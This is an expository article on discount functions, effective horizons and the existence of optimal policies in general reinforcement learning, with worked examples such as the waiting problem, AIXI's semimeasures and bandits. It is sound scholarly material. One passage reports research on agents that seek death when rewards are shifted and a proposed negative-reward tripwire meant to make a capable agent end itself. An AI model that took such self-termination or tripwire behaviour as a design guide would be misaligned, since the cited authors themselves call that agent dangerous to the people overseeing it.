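# Discounting, horizons and the existence of optimal policies in general reinforcement learning

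## The objective of an agent that acts forever

Reinforcement learning is the part of artificial intelligence that studies agents which act step by step and receive a numerical reward after each action. When the number of steps is fixed in advance, the agent can aim for the largest expected total reward. Without a last step, the total may be infinite, or it may keep rising the longer the agent puts something off, so the designer has to define what makes one endless sequence of rewards better than another. Most designers use a discount function, which gives each time step a non-negative weight by which its reward is multiplied before the rewards are added up. The same problem arises in general reinforcement learning, where the environment's behaviour may depend on everything that has happened so far.

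Economists were the first to use the weighted sum. Paul Samuelson wrote it down in 1937 while looking for a way to measure utility, so the theory of choice over time arose as a by-product of that search (Fievet, 2021, *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*). Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who is free to reconsider will carry out the plan that looked best at the start. David Blackwell's 1962 work on dynamic programming studied what happens to the best policy as discounting becomes very weak. Marcus Hutter introduced agents for arbitrary computable environments in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (April 2000).

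### Actions, percepts and histories

At time step t the agent takes an action a_t and then receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a reward r_t. The history before step t is the finite sequence a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 … a_{t−1} e_{t−1}. A policy maps every possible history to an action or to probabilities over actions. An environment assigns a probability to each percept given the history and the latest action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot that acts by moving its motors and sending data packets. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether it has reached a set goal.

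A policy must specify what to do after every history, including those that its own choices would never bring about. A chess policy, for instance, must give a move even in positions it would always avoid.

The set-up makes two simplifications. The first is that the agent and the environment are separate and interact only through actions and percepts. This is accurate for a program that plays chess or a video game, but Leike points out that it is often false of a machine in the world, which is part of what it acts on. The second is that the environment is known. Finding a good policy for a known environment is planning, while learning adds the difficulty of not knowing which environment one is in. Whether an optimal policy exists is a question about planning, but it also arises when the agent has to learn, because an agent with beliefs over many candidate environments can treat their weighted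 mixture as one environment and plan in that.

Most of the literature works with states instead of histories. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the next percept depends only on the current state, which the agent observes, and the action it takes. Many problems fit this model, including most old Atari video games if the last four frames are treated as one observation.

Economists' models of consumption often assume that the utility of a good doesn't depend on what the person consumed the day before. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) gives an example that no fixed utility per meal can represent. Someone chooses pizza or Chinese food every evening, prefers pizza, and dislikes eating the same thing twice in a row. On the first evening, pizza is worth 1.0 and Chinese food 0.8. The evening after a pizza, pizza is worth 0.7 and Chinese food 0.8. The evening after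 Chinese food, pizza is worth 1.0 and Chinese food 0.5.

Letting yesterday's meal be the state would fix the model here, but this requires knowing in advance what has to be remembered. In other problems that may be the number of pizzas ever eaten, or something that happened once, long ago. Taking the complete history as the state always works because it leaves nothing out. An MDP is the special case in which most of the history doesn't matter.

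When complete histories are the states, every state occurs at most once in the agent's lifetime (Hutter, 2003, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*). Algorithms for MDPs typically rely on returning to the same states many times, and theorems about long-run reward often assume that the agent can always get back to where it was. Neither condition holds for general environments. The second is also not very plausible outside games, because some events are irreversible. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives the loss of an arm as an example.

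### Value, optimal value, optimal policy

Write γ_t for the weight on the reward of step t. The value of a policy π after a history h that ends just before step t is the expected weighted sum of the rewards still to come:

V^π(h) = E[ γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + γ_{t+2} r_{t+2} + … | h ]

The expectation is over the randomness in the environment and, if the policy randomises, in the policy. Leike also divides by Γ_t, the sum of the weights from step t onwards, which keeps the value between 0 and 1 whenever the rewards are in that range. After a given history, this divides every policy's value by the same number, so the ranking of policies does not change. The division is impossible if the weights have an infinite sum, as they do when every weight is 1, so the undiscounted calculations below use the formula without dividing.

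The optimal value after h is the supremum of V^π(h) over all policies π, that is, the smallest number that no policy's value exceeds. A supremum is a maximum only if some member of the set equals it. The numbers 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on have the supremum 1 but no maximum, because 1 is not among them.

An optimal policy is one whose value equals the optimal value after every history. Lattimore and Hutter instead define the optimal policy first, and then define the optimal value as the value of that policy. This works as long as an optimal policy exists, which they prove under their assumptions. If none exists, their optimal value is undefined, but the supremum over policies is still defined, so it is the better starting point for checking existence.

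A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the optimal value after every history. Requiring this after every history matters more here than it does for optimal policies. If the weights stay attached to their time steps, a policy that reaches exactly the optimal value at the start also acts optimally after every history it can reach, because any later mistake would have lowered its value at the start. As Leike notes, a policy that is only within ε of the optimal value at the start may be further from it after a later history. Suppose the environment leads the agent into some branch with probability 1/100, and a policy acts as badly as possible there and perfectly elsewhere. If the total at stake is 1, the policy loses at most 0.01 as seen from the start, but it may lose everything once it is in the branch.

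### The waiting problem

In one simple endless decision problem, the agent either waits or stops at each step t = 1, 2, 3, …. Waiting gives zero reward. Stopping at step t gives a reward of t/(t+1), and every later reward is zero. Lattimore and Hutter use the problem with these rewards, and Hutter used it in 2006 with the rewards shifted by one step.

If every weight is 1, the value of a policy is its expected total reward. A deterministic policy is then a choice of when, if ever, to stop.

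| Stop at step | Total reward | Gain from waiting one step more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/20 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 1/132 |
| 100 | 100/101 | 1/10302 |
| never | 0 | – |

The gain from waiting one more step is 1/((t+1)(t+2)), which shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so stopping a step later always earns more. The optimal value is 1, but no policy achieves it. A policy that always waits one more step never stops and earns 0, the lowest possible total.

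Randomising does not help. If a policy stops at step t with probability p_t and never stops with probability q, its expected total is 1 − q − Σ_t p_t/(t+1). This equals 1 only if q and every p_t are zero, which is impossible because these probabilities sum to 1.

An agent that always takes the action with the highest optimal value can end up with no reward. However long the agent has waited, the optimal value is still 1 because it can stop later, while stopping now gives a reward of less than 1. The agent therefore waits at every step and never receives a reward, even though waiting never lowers the optimal value.

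Solving the problem for a finite lifetime of m steps and then letting m grow does not help either. With m steps, the best policy stops at the last step and earns m/(m+1). As m grows, these totals approach 1, but the stopping step moves off to infinity, and the limiting policy waits forever. One could instead fix a large m, but Hutter objects that the lifetime is often unknown in advance, because how long people let a system run depends on how well it does, and that a plain total counts a reward the same whether it comes now or at the end.

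Hutter's 2003 text has a paragraph headed "Immortal agents are lazy", about an agent that earns l consecutive days of holiday by working √l consecutive days. Each day of work gives a reward of 0 and each day of holiday a reward of 1. An agent that lives for 110 days does best to work for 10 and then rest for 100, while one that lives for 10,100 days should work for 100 and then rest for 10,000. The share of life spent working falls as the life gets longer. But if the agent lives forever, working a little longer before resting is always better, so it never takes its holiday.

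In this example, the plain total also fails to distinguish agents that are paid at different rates. An agent that alternates two days of work with four days of holiday is paid on two thirds of all days, and one that alternates one day of each is paid on half of them, but both totals are infinite.

The objective causes these problems. Better learning would not solve them, because Hutter's agent delays even though it knows the rules of its environment completely. Nor does the waiting problem depend on unusual rewards. It has two actions, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. It does not need infinitely many different rewards either, since replacing the reward of t/(t+1) with a reward of 1 with probability t/(t+1) leaves all the expected totals unchanged.

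In practice, it is reasonable to accept a small loss. An agent that stops at step 100 forgoes less than one hundredth, and few people would call that a failure. But this requires choosing a tolerance, which the objective does not contain. In the waiting problem, "the agent that maximises expected total reward" does not specify any agent.

### Four checks on an objective

An objective can go wrong in several places, and the repairs differ, so it pays to examine them one at a time.

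1. Every policy has a value. The expected weighted sum has to exist, as a finite number, for every policy after every history. The plain total meets this condition in the waiting problem, where the agent collects at most one reward that is not zero, and violates it in the holiday problem. Bounded rewards together with weights of finite sum are enough to guarantee it.

2. Some policy attains the best value. This is where the plain total fails in the waiting problem. According to Leike, an optimal policy exists, and even a deterministic one, if the rewards are bounded, the sets of actions and percepts are finite, and the weights have a finite sum; the proof is a compactness argument.

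3. The agent will still want that policy later. Suppose that at every step the agent counts only the rewards of that step and the next, both in full. In the waiting problem its best plan is then always to wait now and stop at the next step. When the next step comes, the best plan is again to wait once more. Each of these plans is optimal by the weights in force when the agent makes it, so the objective passes the previous check at every step, and the agent still earns 0.

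4. The policy can be computed or approximated. Existence proofs need not come with an algorithm. The extreme case is AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which plans in a mixture of all environments that a computer can approximate from below. Leike proves that no algorithm produces a sequence of guesses that always settles on AIXI's actions in the end, but that such an algorithm does exist for an ε-optimal version of the agent.

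## Making the value of an infinite history well defined

The first thing to check about an objective is whether every policy has a value after every history. This requires that the rewards of an infinite history sum to a number, and that the average of these sums over the infinitely many possible histories is also a number. Either condition can fail.

### Why bounded rewards and summable weights suffice

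Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the weights have a finite sum. For any environment, any policy and any history that ends just before step t, each possible future has a running total γ_t r_t + … + γ_m r_m after step m. This total never falls, because no term is negative, and it never exceeds Γ_t, the sum of the weights from step t on, because the term for step k is at most γ_k. It therefore converges to a limit between 0 and Γ_t. The value is the probability-weighted average of these limits over all futures, so it lies in the same range. The argument uses no property of the environment or the policy, so it also covers environments that depend on the whole past.

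Dividing by Γ_t then puts the value between 0 and 1 and keeps values comparable over time. With weights of 2^−t, Γ_t equals 2^−(t−1). Without the division, even a policy that earns 1 at every step would have a value below 0.001 at step 11, and from step 8 onwards every policy would count as ε-optimal for ε = 0.01. With the division, a policy that earns 1 at every step has value 1 after every history. If no weight remains, as happens after a fixed last step, Leike sets the value to 0.

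By the same ceiling, a calculation that ignores all rewards from step m onwards has an error of at most Γ_m/Γ_t. With weights of 2^−t, looking ten steps ahead leaves an error of at most 1/1024. The normalised value also satisfies the Bellman equation, a recursion in which the value of an action is the expectation of (γ_t r_t + Γ_{t+1} V)/Γ_t, where V is the value after the next percept. With weights of 2^−t, this is half the expected next reward plus half the expected next value.

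Restricting rewards to the range from 0 to 1 is a convention. If every reward lies between −b and b, the absolute values of the weighted rewards add up to at most bΓ_t, so the sum of the weighted rewards converges. A finite set of percepts guarantees such a b, because it contains only finitely many rewards. Replacing every reward r with cr + d, where c is positive, turns every value V into cV + d and does not change the ranking of policies. Leike states this last fact on the condition that the environment's probabilities sum to 1. AIXI's model of its environment violates that condition, and the consequences are discussed below.

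### What fails without them

If every weight is 1, the total reward can be infinite, as in the holiday problem. If rewards can be negative, the total may be undefined. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) consider an environment that gives the reward (−1)^n at step n whatever the agent does. The running total oscillates forever, so no agent has a value there, not even an infinite one. Non-negative rewards rule this out because their running total either converges or grows without limit.

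Summable weights do not help if rewards can grow as fast as the weights shrink. With weights of 2^−t, a reward of 2^t at step t adds 1 to the total at every step, and a reward of (−2)^t alternately adds 1 and −1.

Rewards of both signs can also leave the expected total undefined even when every history has a finite total. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin until the first head and then gives a single reward of (−2)^n, where n is the number of tosses. Outcome n has probability 2^−n, so the terms of the expectation are −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on, which have no sum.

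The usual remedy is to sum the positive and negative rewards separately and accept the value if both sums are finite. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (2012) uses this split for MDPs, bounding the optimal values from above through one part and from below through the other. The test can fail even when the running total has a clear limit. In the paper's example, the rewards +2, −1, +2, −1, … have a running total that climbs to infinity, but the positive part sums to +∞ and the negative part to −∞, so their combined value is undefined.

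### Infinite totals and bounded totals

One way to avoid discounting is to require non-negative rewards and allow infinite values. Blackwell called this case positive dynamic programming. Every policy then has a value, but all policies with infinite value tie, however much their rewards differ. In *Positive Dynamic Programming*, a note on Blackwell's article, Peerzada (2024) stresses that Blackwell's earlier results for the discounted case do not generally extend to this one.

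The recursion for the optimal value also becomes ambiguous. In the waiting problem with every weight equal to 1, let u(t) be the optimal value just before step t, given that the agent has not stopped. It must satisfy

u(t) = max( t/(t+1), u(t+1) ).

The constant 1 solves this equation, but so does any larger constant. The equation only compares today's value with tomorrow's, so a solution can include reward that the agent postpones forever and never receives. According to Peerzada, when there are countably many actions, the optimal return is the smallest non-negative solution, which here is 1.

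A stronger restriction is to consider only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Legg and Hutter (2007) adopt it in *Universal Intelligence* for their measure of machine intelligence. They observe that a discount both makes the sum of rewards finite and expresses a preference about when rewards arrive. They wanted a single definition of intelligence, without a free parameter for farsightedness. If the total reward is already bounded, the sum needs no weights, and any preference about timing is already in the rewards. An agent's score is the sum, over all computable environments, of its value in each environment multiplied by 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program for that environment. This sum is also finite, because the factors 2^−K add up to at most 1.

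This approach requires an extra condition on environments. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) addressed the objection that a universe need not respect a bound on reward. They replied that a universe contains no rewards. Reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, so the bound applies to the goal system that does the interpreting, and a designer can build that system to respect it.

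This reply is reasonable, but the condition is more restrictive than it seems. If the set of possible rewards is finite, as in the 2006 report, and r is the smallest positive one, then no history can contain more than 1/r positive rewards, so the reward is zero on all but finitely many steps. Alexander and Hutter use a looser condition, which allows negative rewards and requires only that every agent's expected total reward exist and lie between −1 and 1. An environment can meet it by giving a reward of 1 at each step with a probability that shrinks fast enough over time.

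Neither version guarantees that an optimal policy exists. The waiting problem satisfies the 2007 condition, because its total reward is below 1 in every history, but it has no optimal policy. This is a defect in an objective for choosing what to do, but not in a measure of intelligence, which needs only the value of each agent.

### Unbounded rewards under a growth bound

Some models need rewards with no upper bound, such as the profit of a firm that can grow indefinitely. One can then limit how fast rewards grow along typical histories. Cao and Wang (2026) do this in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* for MDPs with states 1, 2, 3, … and an agent whose preferences may change over time. They choose a function w of the state that is at least 1 everywhere and grows without limit, and assume two things.

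- The size of the reward at state j, seen from a starting state i and k steps ahead, is at most C·δ(k)·(w(i) + w(j)), where C is a constant and the weights δ(k) have a finite sum.
- From any state i, under any action, the expected value of w after one step is at most g·w(i) + b, with g below 1 and b finite.

Under the second assumption, w tends to fall when it is large. Applying the assumption k times shows that the expected value of w after k steps is at most g^k·w(i) + b/(1−g). With g = 1/2 and b = 1, this is never more than w(i) + 2. The expected size of the reward k steps ahead is therefore at most C·δ(k)·(2w(i) + b/(1−g)). Since the weights δ(k) have a finite sum, so do these bounds, and every policy has a finite value. The bound on that value depends on the starting state.

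The result fails without the second assumption. If the state doubles at every step, the reward equals the state, and δ(k) = 2^−k, then each step adds the same amount to the total and the value is infinite. Whether the growth bound holds depends on the environment's dynamics. A designer can check it when the environment is known, but an agent that must consider every computable environment cannot rely on it.

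### De Blanc's theorem

In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, Peter de Blanc (2009) proved that when utility is unbounded, every policy can lack a finite expected utility. His agent exchanges actions and percepts with an unknown environment and assigns a positive probability to every computable environment. He assumes that a positive lower bound on each environment's probability can be computed from the environment's program. The agent's utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of percepts. De Blanc calls it computably unbounded from above if a program can read a finite beginning of a sequence, sometimes certify that the utility will be at least some number, and certify arbitrarily large numbers in this way. If the utility is computably unbounded from above, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it is computably unbounded in both directions,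 the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

The proof compares two growth rates. Let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs in a list of all computer programs prints on the input 0, leaving out those that never finish. No computable function can stay above B forever. If one did, one could use it to write a program, at some position j in the list, that prints a number larger than B(j), which contradicts the definition of B.

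We can build an environment around the program that prints B(j). The environment runs the program, searches for a percept sequence whose certified utility is at least the number printed, and returns that sequence whatever the agent does. The sequence begins with the percepts the agent has already seen, so the agent's experience cannot rule out this environment. The environment's probability has a computable lower bound, and the reciprocal of that bound grows no faster than some computable function of j. B(j) therefore exceeds the reciprocal for infinitely many j. For each such j, utility multiplied by probability is at least 1, so the sum that defines expected utility has infinitely many terms of at least 1 and cannot be finite.

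Summable discount weights do not guarantee finite values when rewards are unbounded. If no reward is negative, the discounted sum is at least γ_1 r_1, which a program can compute from the first percept. If r_1 can also be arbitrarily large and γ_1 is positive, the utility is computably unbounded from above. Every policy then has infinite value, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

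An unbounded utility can have a finite expectation, as when the utility is n² with probability 2^−n. The divergence requires a prior that includes environments whose utility grows faster than any computable probability can fall. De Blanc (2007) had already shown, in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, that for a single choice a computable utility function has convergent expectations if and only if it is bounded.

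De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this problem. The agent could consider fewer environments, or its utility could depend on something other than its percepts, in which case the theorem no longer applies. The utility could also be uncomputable. For example, the Kolmogorov complexity of a percept sequence, which is the length of the shortest program that generates it, is an unbounded utility with a finite expectation. De Blanc thinks a bounded utility may be the simplest choice, and bounded rewards with summable weights give one.

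### When the probabilities do not sum to 1

AIXI has bounded rewards and summable weights, but its mixture of environments is only a semimeasure, meaning that after some histories the probabilities of the possible next percepts sum to less than 1. This happens because some environments in the mixture eventually stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can pick these out in advance.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, read the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. If no percept arrives, the interaction ends because the policy has no new history to act on. They prove that every policy has the same value as in an ordinary environment with one extra state. The agent enters this state with the missing probability, can never leave it, and receives reward 0 at every step there. The two values are equal because the value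 multiplies each reward by the probability of the history that leads to it, so a history that ends contributes nothing further, as if every later reward were 0. Values remain between 0 and 1.

The death reading depends on how value is defined. Some definitions of AIXI count rewards only in histories that go on forever, so an action that gives a large reward once and then ends the interaction has no value. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an agent following such a definition does not maximise expected reward when the environment is a semimeasure.

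Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a small example that they call the perilous environment. Action 1 pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but with probability 1/2 the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The weights are 2^−t. An agent that always chooses 1 has the value 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always chooses 2 receives the reward of step t with probability 2^−t, so its value is

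2 · (1/2 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 1/4 + 1/8 · 1/8 + …) = 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

The two actions have the same expected reward at the first step, since a half chance of 2 is worth as much as a certain 1. Action 2 is worse overall because it puts every later reward at risk.

### Adding a constant to every reward

With ordinary probabilities, adding d to every reward adds d to every normalised value. In the perilous environment, it adds d only for the steps the agent survives. An agent that always chooses 1 survives every step and gains d, so its value becomes 1 + d. An agent that always chooses 2 gains d · (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = d/3, so its value becomes (2 + d)/3.

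| Added to every reward | Rewards of actions 1 and 2 | Value of always 1 | Value of always 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| −1/2 | 1/2 and 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| −3 | −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 |

The ranking reverses at d = −1/2, and the optimal policy changes at the same point. Both rewards are still positive there, so the agent starts to seek death well before the rewards become negative.

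Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death if rewards are non-negative and some other action has a positive value. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever there is one. Alexander and Hutter compare this to a slot machine, which a player should never leave if it always pays between 0 and 1 dollars and should leave at once if it pays between −1 and 0.

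This happens because death keeps its implicit reward of 0 while every other reward shifts. A designer can restore the invariance by including the death state explicitly in the environment and shifting its reward with the others. Martin and colleagues also consider exploiting the effect by giving an agent negative rewards, so that it would end itself once it became capable enough, but they concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous.

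In the waiting problem, shifting the rewards by a constant can determine whether an optimal policy exists. Suppose that stopping ends the interaction, every weight is 1, and we subtract 1 from each reward. Each step of waiting then gives a reward of −1, and stopping at step t gives −1/(t+1). The total is −1/2 for stopping at step 1, −4/3 for stopping at step 2, and lower still for each later step. Stopping at step 1 is therefore optimal, whereas no policy was optimal before the shift.

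An agent that has to learn the risk of death faces a further difficulty, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose it is unsure whether it is in the perilous environment or a safe copy in which action 2 always pays 2. Each time it chooses 2 and survives, the odds of the perilous environment halve, so after ten survivals they are 1/1024 of their original value. No percept can raise them again. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that, along the history that AIXI actually experiences, its estimate of the chance of death tends to 0, whatever the true chance. However, if it always avoids the dangerous action, it may go on believing that the action would kill it.

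### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that missing probability has much to do with death. A program that stops producing predictions may just be a poor predictor, in which case the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next. On this reading, a semimeasure represents a set of ordinary probability distributions, each assigning the missing probability to possible continuations differently. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, which extends expectation to non-additive probabilities. For bounded utilities, it equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, so the agent assumes the worst about whatever it cannot predict.

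If the possible rewards are finite in number, non-negative and include 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value then equals the value under the death reading. In the perilous environment the only rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation is a reward of 1 forever. If the predictions run out at step t, which has probability 2^−t, an agent that always chooses 2 gets 2 at each step before t and 1 at every step from t on. Its discounted total is 2 − 2^−(t−1), which averages to 4/3 over t. Always choosing 1 is worth 1, so the ignorance reading reverses the death reading's ranking.

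It also removes the dependence on the constant. Every distribution in the set is an ordinary one, so adding d to all rewards, including those in the worst continuation, adds d to the value of every policy. The drawback is its pessimism, and Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating the shortfall as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. As an alternative, they mention looking for a principled way to normalise the probabilities. The standard normalisation scales up the remaining probabilities until they sum to 1. In the perilous environment, this amounts to ignoring the danger and gives always choosing 2 a value of 2.

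## Choosing a discount function and its horizon

If rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum, every policy has a finite value. Infinitely many weight sequences meet this condition, and the designer's choice among them determines how far ahead the agent looks and whether it looks further ahead as it gets older. The weights compared below are fixed for each time step, so the reward at step 50 has weight γ_50 whatever the current step is. Weights that depend on the delay from the current step, such as hyperbolic weights, can make an agent abandon its own plans.

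### How far ahead an agent looks

Leike measures farsightedness by the effective horizon. This is the smallest number of steps after which at most a fraction ε of the remaining weight is left:

H_t(ε) = min { k : Γ_{t+k} / Γ_t ≤ ε }

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rewards from step t + H_t(ε) onwards change the normalised value by at most ε. The table gives the horizon for five kinds of weights, first as a formula and then in steps for ε = 0.01 at ages 100 and 1,000, where age is the current step number. The step counts are for a lifetime of 1,000 steps, a geometric factor of 0.99 and a power of β = 2.

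| Weights | γ_t | Γ_t | H_t(ε) | Age 100 | Age 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime m | 1 up to step m, then 0 | m − t + 1 | (m − t + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up | 892 | 1 |
| Geometric | γ^t, with 0 < γ < 1 | γ^t/(1 − γ) | ln ε / ln γ, rounded up | 459 | 459 |
| Subgeometric | e^(−√t)/√t | ≈ 2e^(−√t) | ≈ 2√t·ln(1/ε) + (ln(1/ε))² | 114 | 313 |
| Power | t^−β, with β > 1 | ≈ t^(1−β)/(β − 1) | ≈ (ε^(−1/(β−1)) − 1)·t | 9,851 | 98,951 |
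| Near-harmonic | 1/(t ln² t), from t = 2 | ≈ 1/ln t | ≈ t^(1/ε) − t | about 10^200 | about 10^300 |

For geometric weights, Γ_{t+k}/Γ_t equals γ^k, which does not depend on the age t, so the horizon is the same throughout the agent's life. With γ = 0.99, this ratio first falls below 0.01 after 459 steps.

Power weights are easiest to analyze in the variant 1/(t(t+1)), which Hutter calls quadratic. Since 1/(t(t+1)) = 1/t − 1/(t+1), the sum from t onward telescopes to Γ_t = 1/t, and the fraction remaining after k steps is t/(t+k). This fraction falls to 0.01 at k = 99t, which is 9,900 steps at age 100. The weights t^−2 have nearly the same horizon, 9,851 steps at age 100.

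Subgeometric weights lie between these two, with a horizon that grows roughly like the square root of age. Leike's table lists √t instead of the 2√t in the formula above, but the factor of 2 follows from his approximation of Γ_t. Near-harmonic weights shrink about as slowly as a summable sequence can, and their horizon soon becomes too large to be physically meaningful.

A horizon length is hard to interpret without its ε. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter give an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) = 20 steps and say that it will not plan further. But more than a third of the discount weight (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36) lies beyond those 20 steps. Hutter's definition uses ε = 1/2 and gives 14 steps, while ε = 0.01 gives 90.

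The horizon is also useful in learning. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) study Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The agent needs to follow each policy for that long because a policy whose rewards come late looks bad if the agent drops it early.

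### The waiting problem with discounting

In the waiting problem, stopping at step t is now worth γ_t · t/(t+1). Waiting one step more is better exactly when

γ_{t+1}/γ_t > t(t+2)/(t+1)² = 1 − 1/(t+1)².

For geometric weights the left side is always γ, so the agent waits as long as t + 1 is less than 1/√(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 this bound is 3.16, and the agent stops at step 3. The values of stopping at steps 2, 3 and 4 are 0.540, 0.547 and 0.525. With γ = 0.99 the bound is exactly 10, so steps 9 and 10 tie at a value of 0.822. With a fixed lifetime of m steps, the agent still stops at step m.

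The agent may also meet the problem later in life, at age s. The problem's nth step then falls at age s + n − 1, and stopping there is worth γ_{s+n−1} · n/(n+1).

| Weights | Best step to stop, starting at age 1 | Starting at age 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of 1,000 | 1,000 | 901 |
| 0.9^t | 3 | 3 |
| 0.99^t | 9 or 10 | 9 or 10 |
| e^(−√t)/√t | 1 | 4 |
| t^−2 | 1 | 7 |
| 1/(t ln² t) | 1 (starting at age 2) | 8 |

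With weights t^−2, stopping at step n is worth 1/(n(n+1)) to an agent of age 1. This value is largest at n = 1, so the agent stops immediately for a reward of 1/2. An agent of age 100 waits until the seventh step and collects 7/8, and an agent of age 10,000 waits until the seventieth.

A long horizon does not make an agent wait long. The decision to wait depends on the ratio of neighbouring weights, while the horizon depends on how much weight lies in the distant future. At age 100, the horizon is about 10^200 steps for the near-harmonic discount and about 10^4 for t^−2, yet the agents stop at steps 8 and 7. The agent with a factor of 0.99 looks 459 steps ahead but stops by step 10, because the gain from each further step soon becomes smaller than the one per cent it loses by waiting.

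Each of these agents stops, but the problem without discounting reappears as discounting weakens. With a discount factor of 0.9999, steps 99 and 100 are tied as the best time to stop, and as the factor approaches 1 the best time goes to infinity. The limiting policy waits forever, as it does when a fixed lifetime grows without bound.

### Reasons for each choice

A fixed lifetime of m steps is right when the designer knows m and cares equally about every reward up to step m, so that the goal is to maximise their plain sum. Lattimore and Hutter object that the lifetime is difficult to know, and that questions about long-run behaviour become meaningless because rewards after step m don't count.

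Geometric weights follow from a constant risk of death. Suppose the agent survives each step with probability γ and earns nothing after it dies. The chance that it is alive to receive a reward k steps from now is γ^k, so its expected undiscounted total is the geometrically weighted sum. With γ = 0.99 it lives for 100 steps on average. A fixed interest rate also gives geometric weights, because at 5 per cent per step a payment of 1 due in k steps is worth 1/1.05^k today. Geometric weights are also easy to work with, because in an MDP they make the best action in a state independent of the agent's age.

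Both justifications determine γ only if the risk or the interest rate is known. Otherwise the designer still has to pick γ, and with it a time scale of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Hutter made this objection in 2003, noting that damping future rewards replaces an arbitrary lifetime with an arbitrary time scale.

Power weights don't require choosing a time scale in advance, because their horizon is proportional to the agent's age. An agent of age 200 discounts a delay of 20 steps as much as an agent of age 100 discounts a delay of 10. Hutter finds this plausible for people too, since a person of age k rarely plans for more than about the next k years. In 2006 he recommended the weights 1/t².

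The agent's age can act as a time scale, however. With weights t^−2, the first step carries 6/π², or about 61 per cent, of the total weight, so a newly started agent optimizes mainly for its first reward. A designer could start the clock at 100 instead of 1, but would then have to justify that choice.

The argument from the risk of death can also lead to power weights. Suppose the risk is constant but unknown, and the agent's beliefs about its survival probability γ have the density 2(1 − γ) between 0 and 1. The chance of living to receive the reward of step t is then

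∫ 2(1 − γ) γ^(t−1) dγ = 2/(t(t+1)),

which is twice the quadratic weight. At step 1 this agent gives itself a chance of 1/3 of reaching the next step. At step 100 the chance is 100/102, because having survived so long is evidence that the risk is low. A lengthening horizon is what a constant risk implies for an agent that has to infer the risk from its own survival. The density matters, though, and a different one would give a different rate of growth.

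### Tasks that outlast the horizon

The main objection to a constant horizon is that, whatever its length, some task needs a longer one. In Hutter's example, five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe but far too few for chess. The horizon can be too short even when it is longer than the task. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 1/2 at every step, or start a project that gives no reward for 100 steps and a reward of 1 at every step after that. With a discount factor of 0.99, the project has a normalised value of 0.99^100, or about 0.37, against 0.5 for the steady reward. The agent refuses the project at every age, although its horizon for ε = 0.01 is 459 steps.

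With quadratic weights, the project is worth t/(t + 100) at age t, which exceeds 1/2 once the agent is older than 100. The best time to start is step 241, because starting sooner gives up too much early income. This agent eventually takes on a project of any length.

The same thing happens when the agent has to learn. In a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines, the agent repeatedly pulls one of several levers, or arms, and each arm pays rewards from its own unchanging distribution. Suppose that arm A always pays 1/2, while arm B pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent gives the good case a probability of 1/20. A single pull of B would settle the question. With a factor of 0.9, pulling B once and then keeping the better arm is worth

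1/20 · 1 + 19/20 · 0.9 · 1/2 = 0.4775,

which is less than the 0.5 from A. The calculation is the same at every age, so the agent pulls A forever and never finds out whether B was better. A factor of 0.99 would make it try B here, but not if the probability of the good case were 1/200.

When rewards are random, the agent can even try the better arm, get poor rewards by chance and never return to it. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, by Brezzi and Lai (2000), proves that learning is incomplete for optimal policies in discounted bandits, generalising a 1974 result of Rothschild. The survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) reports Kelly's 1981 finding that such policies begin by gathering information, gradually move away from that, and end by always choosing the same arm. Kelly also showed that the corresponding rule without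 discounting learns completely. Lattimore and Hutter compare policies by their regret, the shortfall against always pulling the best arm. Regret grows linearly with the number of steps for the Bayesian policy with geometric discounting, but only logarithmically for other algorithms.

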